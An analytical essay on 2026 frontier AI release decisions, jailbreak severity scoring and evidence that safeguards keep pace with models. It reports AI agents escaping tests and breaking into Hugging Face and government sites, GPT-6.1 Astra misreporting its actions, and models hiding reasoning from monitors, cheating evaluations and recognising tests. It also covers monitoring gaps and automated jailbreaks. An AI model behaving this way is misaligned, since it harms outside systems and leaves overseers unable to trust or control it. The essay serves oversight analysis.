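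Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to the company told teiss that the government had tested Fable before launch and approved it, which would mean officials changed their minds within days.

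Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a model. It said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

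### Did the bypass add any danger?

Anthropic then tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. A criminal who used the Amazon method would have gained nothing he couldn't get from other models.

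The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report, agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Anthropic had shown her the report, so she wasn't chosen at random, but CyberScoop found other experts who disagreed with the government.

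However, Anthropic somewhat understated the failure. Its statement on 12 June described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and didn't mention an exploit. At the end of June it acknowledged the exploit demonstration but still called the work routine and defensive. Yet Anthropic's published categories put exploit development under high-risk dual use, which Fable's classifiers are supposed to block. The safeguards therefore let through something they were meant to stop, although the task was an easy one.

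The Amazon researchers may also have obtained less than their method allowed. The comparison with weaker models shows that the outputs they got were harmless, but to show that the method was harmless, someone would have to push it as far as it would go on harder tasks. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and nobody seems to have produced evidence against that.

The available evidence supports Anthropic's position on this bypass more than the government's. The government's broader worry that someone would find a worse bypass was reasonable, but AISI's interim results supported it much better than the Amazon report did. Anthropic had published those results on launch day.

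### The return, and what switching off cost

The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June, before the public got Fable back, even though Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards. The government could choose who got Mythos 5, and with a small group of trusted American users that probably mattered more than any classifier. Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the restrictions in a letter on 30 June. Fable was back the next day.

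In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also interrupts programmers more often during harmless coding and debugging, although the bypass it blocks had offered attackers nothing new.

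Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model while it still had the old safeguards.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access. But Anthropic acted under a legal order it disagreed with, so the episode doesn't show that a company would withdraw a profitable model on its own initiative. Fable had also been public for only three days, so few customers had probably come to depend on it.

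Withdrawal was also imprecise. The government had restricted only foreigners, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had no tool for checking nationality. People who used a model for spreadsheets lost it too, although the complaint was about hacking. The first Glasswing partners to regain Mythos 5 had gone without it for two weeks, and others waited longer. Danny Jenkins, the head of the security company ThreatLocker, complained in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". The article added that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show similar abilities.

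Before launch, a developer could prepare for this by building a way to restrict only some kinds of requests. Fable already had most of such a system, since Anthropic sent nearly all biology questions to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic could do the same with every security-related request while it investigated a report, other users would hardly notice. That might not have satisfied officials who no longer trusted the classifiers to recognise such requests, but it would have given them an option between full access and none.

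### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
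- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if they think the sum is too low for the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0, however broad or easy it is.

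Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and if a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as serious. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the jailbreak would score 0, because every scanner already detects it.

This score is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, because a security team has limited time and shouldn't spend it on jailbreaks that only enable what any free tool can do. It has the same weakness as other tests of marginal risk when used to measure how dangerous AI has become, because every new release raises the baseline for the next. A jailbreak's score could drop from 3 to 0 in a year only because rivals had released models that do the same harm without a jailbreak, even though the public would be less safe.

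The Amazon finding would apparently score 0 on this scale, since weaker models could do everything in it. Anthropic had argued for the same verdict, and it wrote the first draft of the scale after losing its product for 19 days. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and it helps that Amazon is working on it too. But the score depends almost entirely on whether other models can do the same, and in June the main tests of that came from Anthropic. An outside body such as CAISI or AISI could run the same comparison, probably within days, and could also test whether the technique leads to anything worse when developed further. This would give a government a much better basis for deciding whether to keep a model offline.

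## What has made developers hold models back?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June because the government ordered it to, so we can learn little from it about when a developer would choose to stop a release. Such choices matter because a safety policy that has never stopped a release may permit everything. OpenAI's record is more useful because between June and September 2026 it limited one release, delayed another and cancelled a third, each for a different reason.

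### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began with about 20 partners, and Quartz reported that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

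The government wanted time to test the security of new models. Its request seems to have come from a general worry about what such models can do, rather than from a particular flaw that OpenAI then had to fix.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI or the US government decided to limit the release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said the government had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. The government had forced Anthropic's best models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. According to The Information, Sam Altman told his staff that a limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible.

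OpenAI also objected publicly. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company as saying this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Sol's wider release followed in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to write working exploits. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment.

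Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. The Chinese journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests in July. In early August, Britain's AISI described unauthorised actions that both companies' latest models took on the internet during a routine evaluation.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents and main training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It later tested the safeguards its public models had at the time, and believes they would have prevented the attack. If so, the models being tested without those safeguards put outsiders in more danger than the public models did.

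Release decisions determine who may give a model instructions, so they offer little protection against agents that attack a company without being told to. A developer also can't simply stop testing what models can do with their safeguards reduced, because it needs those tests to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then restored it piece by piece under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

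### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them, with no human help.
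- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at this level even during development, so the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

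By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that Astra could break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer running it.

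Meanwhile OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and to stay within its instructions. Its own comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol show large improvements.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden hacking requests that use a jailbreak | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to attack surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident | 56% of trials | Never |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

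OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Classifiers check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. In the internal version, if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a lot for a company already short of it.

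OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, but initially let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI designed the Hugging Face test after the attack, when it already knew which behaviour to look for. Astra's perfect result in the table is therefore good evidence that it won't repeat that attack, but weaker evidence that it won't carry out a different one.

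OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to commit sabotage, it could sometimes do so without alerting the monitors. OpenAI responds that Astra is less likely than Sol to misbehave. That may well be true, but developers use monitoring in case such judgments are wrong.

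### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Within weeks, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that some agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

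On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. An agent with both faults might cancel a colleague's booking to get you a meeting room and then tell you that the room had been free.

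The capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework don't explain this decision, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the Critical level. GPT-6.1 failed because it behaved worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, and Jain said only that it "didn't quite meet the bar". To its credit, OpenAI seems to have applied a stricter standard than its published thresholds, but outsiders can't check how it applied that standard without seeing it.

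Cancelling the model was also easier than cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have been. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI kept selling a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol (prices are in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). OpenAI gave up one update to its best model, which was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a new generation.

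The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected the views of independent researchers, who mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate over it peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, and that OpenAI's information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

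Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision great news but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix its cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed, saying "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". This seems unfair to a company that had just cancelled a finished model, though one cancellation doesn't amount to the enforceable limits Newman-Griffis wants.

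### Was GPT-6.2 Astra clearly better?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's system card, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning.

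OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because it misreported its own actions, then released a model with an uncomfortably similar fault: it was less candid than GPT-6 Astra about its difficulties. The new fault may be much milder, because failing to mention an obstacle isn't as bad as lying about an action. But without GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had changed its standard for release.

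Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly. But he argues that similar scores mean the company is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. He has a point, because a model that recognises tests more often needs better results to justify the same confidence.

Before the launch, OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals after finding that it had become less resistant to jailbreaks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) also reports stricter cyber safeguards, which may hinder some legitimate security research. OpenAI increased its monitoring as well, because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that was rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI.

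### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

A week later, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies, who said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale and that researchers had found them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

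Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

It is reasonable to take the doubts of these two dozen anonymous sources seriously, because they know about models that almost nobody else can examine and their account fits what OpenAI has published about Astra's ability to evade monitoring. But two dozen people can't establish what thousands of employees think, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

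OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson pointed to the delay in training Anthropic's next model.

That delay is unusual because no accident, threshold or government request forced it. Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The delay was also a change of attitude for Anthropic. In August, as OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

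### What holding back achieves while internal use continues

Keeping a model internal removes most of the danger from criminals, but it achieves less when the model itself is the problem.

Suppose a model oversteps its instructions once in every 100,000 tasks. The public would give it 100 million tasks a day, and the company's own staff one million. Cancelling the release would cut the expected number of incidents from 1,010 a day to ten. But the remaining ten would happen close to the company's code, its training systems and the weights of its other models, where a single incident could do much more damage.

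GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported what it did, which is a danger to OpenAI's engineers as well as its customers. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe for both internal and external use. OpenAI had by then introduced an alignment check that a model must pass before staff may use it. For faults like these, that check matters more than the decision about release.

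Keeping the best models internal permanently would also widen the gap between what the companies have and what everyone else can use, though the public might still get some of the benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read the proof without access to the model. Mills mentions that companies could share more benefits this way by selling products made with a frontier model instead of the model itself. This works for proofs and perhaps for new drugs, but less well for a hospital that needs its own computers examined.

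### Policies, pressure and late safeguards

| Decision | What prompted it | Did the company's published policy clearly require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | A request from the White House | No |
| Two-week pause in training | The attack on Hugging Face | No |
| Delay to Astra | Tests of its hacking ability | Yes |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | The company's own concerns about security and alignment | No |

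The delay to Astra is the best evidence that a written policy can bind a company. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance. When it could no longer rule out that Astra had crossed that threshold, it stopped some of its own work and said so the next day. The delay also came at a bad time commercially. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, disappointing some investors, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

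But OpenAI was also under a lot of pressure. Its agents had just attacked another company, and according to TechSpot, OpenAI announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that didn't slow down. By September it also faced resignations and public warnings from former researchers, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. It cancelled GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI's safety reasons may still have been true, but we can't tell from these cases what it would have done without this pressure.

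刘 describes online sceptics who suspected that a "safety pause" might be marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Marketing is a possible motive, but a bad training run doesn't fit Astra well, since OpenAI released it within a month and it was much more capable than Sol. The sceptics also complained that outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own judgement, which is harder to answer.

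The delays are also evidence of poor preparation. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, anticipated more dangerous levels of hacking ability, but the company was still tightening the isolation of its research systems and extending its monitoring when Astra arrived. If those safeguards had been ready, it might not have needed to delay the model. A company that prepares well may rarely have to stop a release, so the number of releases it has stopped is a poor measure of its caution.

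## What evidence would show that controls are keeping pace with new models?

OpenAI had to delay Astra because some of its safeguards weren't ready when the model was. A single delay may result from bad luck or bad planning. If every new model is delayed for the same reason, and each delay is longer than the last, the company's controls are falling behind.

A developer that says its controls are keeping pace should mean something that could turn out to be false. A reasonable definition has two conditions, which apply separately to each dangerous capability:

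1. Tested safeguards are ready by the time the developer releases the model.
2. The safeguard lag does not grow from one generation of models to the next.

Safeguard lag is the time from when a model reaches a dangerous capability to when tested safeguards for it are ready. A developer can always meet the first condition by waiting, however long the lag is. The second condition also matters because, during the wait, the developer has a dangerous model inside the company and faces growing pressure to release it.

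### The lag for Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos is a convenient example because Anthropic held the model back until it considered its safeguards ready, then released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

The start of the lag is less clear. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but must have had it for a while before then. If its staff first used the model on 24 February, the lag was 105 days. The end is also debatable, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was partway through its attack on the safeguards when Fable came out, and Anthropic added another classifier before Fable returned on 1 July.

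| Lag counted from | To the release on 9 June | To the return on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February (assumed first internal use) | 105 days | 127 days |
| 7 April (announcement) | 63 days | 85 days |

None of these figures shows whether Anthropic is keeping pace, because a trend needs at least two intervals measured in the same way. The 105 days for Mythos can't be compared with the 27 days OpenAI took to release Astra after its first public warning, because OpenAI had already been using Astra internally before it gave the warning.

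Even a consistent series would need several models to show a trend. If the lag varied at random, it would still rise across three successive generations one time in six, and across four one time in 24. With a new generation every four months, seeing four would take a year. That is too long to wait before acting on a missing safeguard, so the first condition has to apply to every release.

Developers could make the lag much easier to measure by testing saved versions of a model at regular intervals during training and counting the lag from when one first crosses the threshold. The lag would end when outside testers had attacked the safeguards and found that they met a standard set beforehand.

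### When a steady lag isn't good enough

A lag of 105 days is worse when models are improving quickly. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, AISI found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance rises by about 35% in 105 days. If it doubled every four months, it would rise by about 83% in that time, and the safeguards would be protecting against a model that was well out of date.

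Progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling time has shortened.

Open-weight models also limit how long the lag can safely be, because a developer's safeguards do little once criminals can download an equivalent model. In 2026, AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A lag of three and a half months is only slightly shorter than the low end of the new range. Because the gap has shrunk, a developer may be falling behind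 even if its lag stays the same.

### Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak

The best-known evidence that safeguards are improving is that experts need longer to break them. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase.

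This is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two generations of models, and protection varied between companies. Several hours is also a short delay for a criminal who wants to cause a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported similarly mixed evidence about attacks on safeguards.

Expert hours also stop being a good measure once attackers can automate the work. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic compared its own automated attacker with the best human entries from its bug bounties, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

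The participants weren't working all that time, so the system's advantage in hours of work is smaller than it looks. But the result still affects how to interpret any trend in expert hours. Suppose an expert needs 10 hours to break one generation's safeguards and 40 hours to break the next, so the newer safeguards look four times stronger. If attackers then get a tool that does 10 hours of expert work in one hour, the newer safeguards last four hours, less than half the 10 hours the older ones originally lasted.

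A better measure would be the least effort needed for a successful attack, using the best tools available at the time. Testers should also attack old safeguards with new tools. If they can now break last year's safeguards in minutes, a developer can't assume that this year's will last until the next model is ready. Because attack tools change over time, Fable's 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing without a universal jailbreak can't be compared directly with an earlier model's hours.

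### Time to repair one

Safeguards that break often may still be adequate if the developer repairs them quickly. When Anthropic activated its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, it included a plan for rapid response and warned that the safeguards' effectiveness might change as attackers and defenders adapted to each other.

Public figures on repair times are scarce. Anthropic had a new classifier against the Amazon bypass working within 19 days of the government's order. But Fable was offline at the time, and Anthropic was under extraordinary pressure to restore it, so this is weak evidence of how long an ordinary repair takes.

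An average can also hide the repairs that matter most. If a developer takes one day to fix each of nine jailbreaks and 90 days to fix the tenth, its median repair time is one day and its mean is just under ten. Yet the tenth jailbreak accounts for 90 of the 99 days on which users could exploit a known flaw. Developers should publish their slowest repair times for serious flaws as well as their typical ones.

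Repair time usually runs from when the developer learns of a jailbreak, although criminals may have been using it for months. A company that stops looking for jailbreaks could have an excellent repair time, because it would only hear about the few that other people reported. Repair times are useful only alongside evidence of how hard the company is looking.

### Harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked

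For hacking, the most encouraging results come from Anthropic's test with an automated attacker, whose success rate fell from 73% on Opus 4.7 to 5% on Fable 5. Because the models faced the same kind of test, this is better evidence of a trend than results from separate contests, but it doesn't show what happens when someone invents a new attack.

A developer can reduce the harmful requests it misses just by blocking more of everything. Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones:

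| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 2,000 |
| Strict | 10 | 30,000 |

The strict setting misses a fifth as many harmful requests, but it uses the same classifier. The switch may well be worthwhile for biological weapons, but tightening the setting with each new model would eventually block nearly everything useful. To show that the technology is keeping pace, a developer needs a classifier that misses fewer harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones, or blocks fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks after Fable's launch therefore counts as progress only if the new classifier catches about as many dangerous requests as the old one.

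Results for biology also don't carry over to hacking. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, compares classifiers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both first use probes that need little compute, then send difficult cases to a language model. Anthropic got strong results against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Google DeepMind worked on hacking, which the review describes as harder, and found that existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time whichever method it used. That rate is high enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

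### The share of activity that developers monitor

Developers should report how much of their models' activity they monitor, because a monitor can't catch problems in activity it doesn't cover. OpenAI has the best public series of these figures, partly because it gave outsiders access. In July and August 2026, a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. The monitor didn't yet cover reinforcement learning runs.

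*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could in principle have used to avoid it. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked this.

Monitoring has expanded since then. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that by late October the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI said it monitored all internal uses in which models have tools. This is an improvement, but it came after the models were capable enough to attack Hugging Face.

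High monitoring coverage can make controls look more effective than they are. If a company monitors 94% of activity and its monitor detects 80% of the serious misbehaviour in that activity, it catches about 75% overall (0.94 × 0.8). This estimate assumes that misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, but a model that can identify unmonitored activity could misbehave only there.

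A company can also forget to switch on a good safeguard. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the danger was probably limited. But red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because they worked wherever Anthropic used them.

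### Serious incidents per unit of use

In principle, the most direct evidence is the number of incidents relative to how much people use the models. A service with ten times as many users will have more incidents even if it is just as safe.

The number of known incidents depends on whether companies look for them. Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search its old test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* encourages other companies to do the same. Without that search, Anthropic's public record would have looked better even though its models were just as dangerous.

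Suppose a developer detects two serious incidents in the first half of a year and six in the second, when its models are used three times as much. The rate per use looks unchanged. But if its monitoring caught 25% of incidents in the first period and 50% in the second, the true totals were about eight and 12, so the rate per use fell by half. Better monitoring can easily make a company look as if it is becoming less safe.

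Total harm matters as well as the rate of incidents. If use grows tenfold while the rate halves, there are five times as many incidents. When incidents are rare, chance also strongly affects how many occur in a given year. A company whose models cause one disaster every two years on average still has about a 61% chance of having none in any given year.

Companies' threat reports have a different weakness, which is that they leave out attempts that succeeded unnoticed. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped people from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Such reports show that people attempt these things and that monitoring catches some of them. But the number of blocked attempts could rise either because more criminals are trying or because the company has got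 better at noticing them.

National incident records can't yet supply the missing evidence. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The summer's cluster of break-ins is alarming, but there is no reliable earlier rate to compare it with.

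### Tests that can no longer rule out danger

A developer can skip the strongest safeguards if its tests show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The tests can no longer show this once models pass them, as happened with most of Anthropic's quick biology tests and OpenAI's first test of writing exploits.

A drop in the number of tests that can still rule out danger is a useful warning. If the number falls faster than the developer can write new tests or build safeguards, controls are not keeping pace. But a developer could raise the number by adding very hard tests that every model fails, even if a model could do serious damage without passing them. A new test should count only if failing it is good evidence that the model can't cause the harm in question.

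A low score may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. AISI found that when it let agents use more computing power, both their measured abilities and the apparent speed of progress changed. A model that fails a test run with little computing power may pass it when a determined attacker uses more.

The models' behaviour makes this worse. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can't take a score at face value if the model got it by breaking the rules of the test. In April, AISI had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name, despite initial measures to prevent this. An agent that can identify its tester may also be able to infer how the tester wants it to behave.

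### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Another way to keep pace is to limit how capable models become until safeguards catch up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity for this. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from a very large body of text.

The developer runs the model on text that wasn't in its training data and records the probability it gives to each next word fragment. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice between two equally likely options.

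By Pachocki's figures, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code (a perplexity of about 2.7), and the loss had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1) when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Under the proposal Kaplan (2026) summarises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

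This is appealing because it would make a company prove that its monitoring works before building a stronger model. The company would also know the loss early, before reinforcement learning had taught the model to carry out long tasks. But a model's loss doesn't show what it can do after that training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

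Kaplan gives further examples, using an index of overall capability that Anthropic calculates:

| Models | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Both about 0.904 | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | About 0.876 and 0.902 | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 130, 133 and 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was much less capable overall. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

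Kaplan also objects that a company could change its score by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test, and that if companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make models capable. Companies measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves.

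Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behaved the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they would, especially if companies tried to get round the limit.

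Halving the speed of progress would still be valuable, because it would give people working on safeguards twice as long. Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone. It would be sensible to use loss as an early warning, so that when it falls below an agreed level, the developer has to test the model more thoroughly before training it further.

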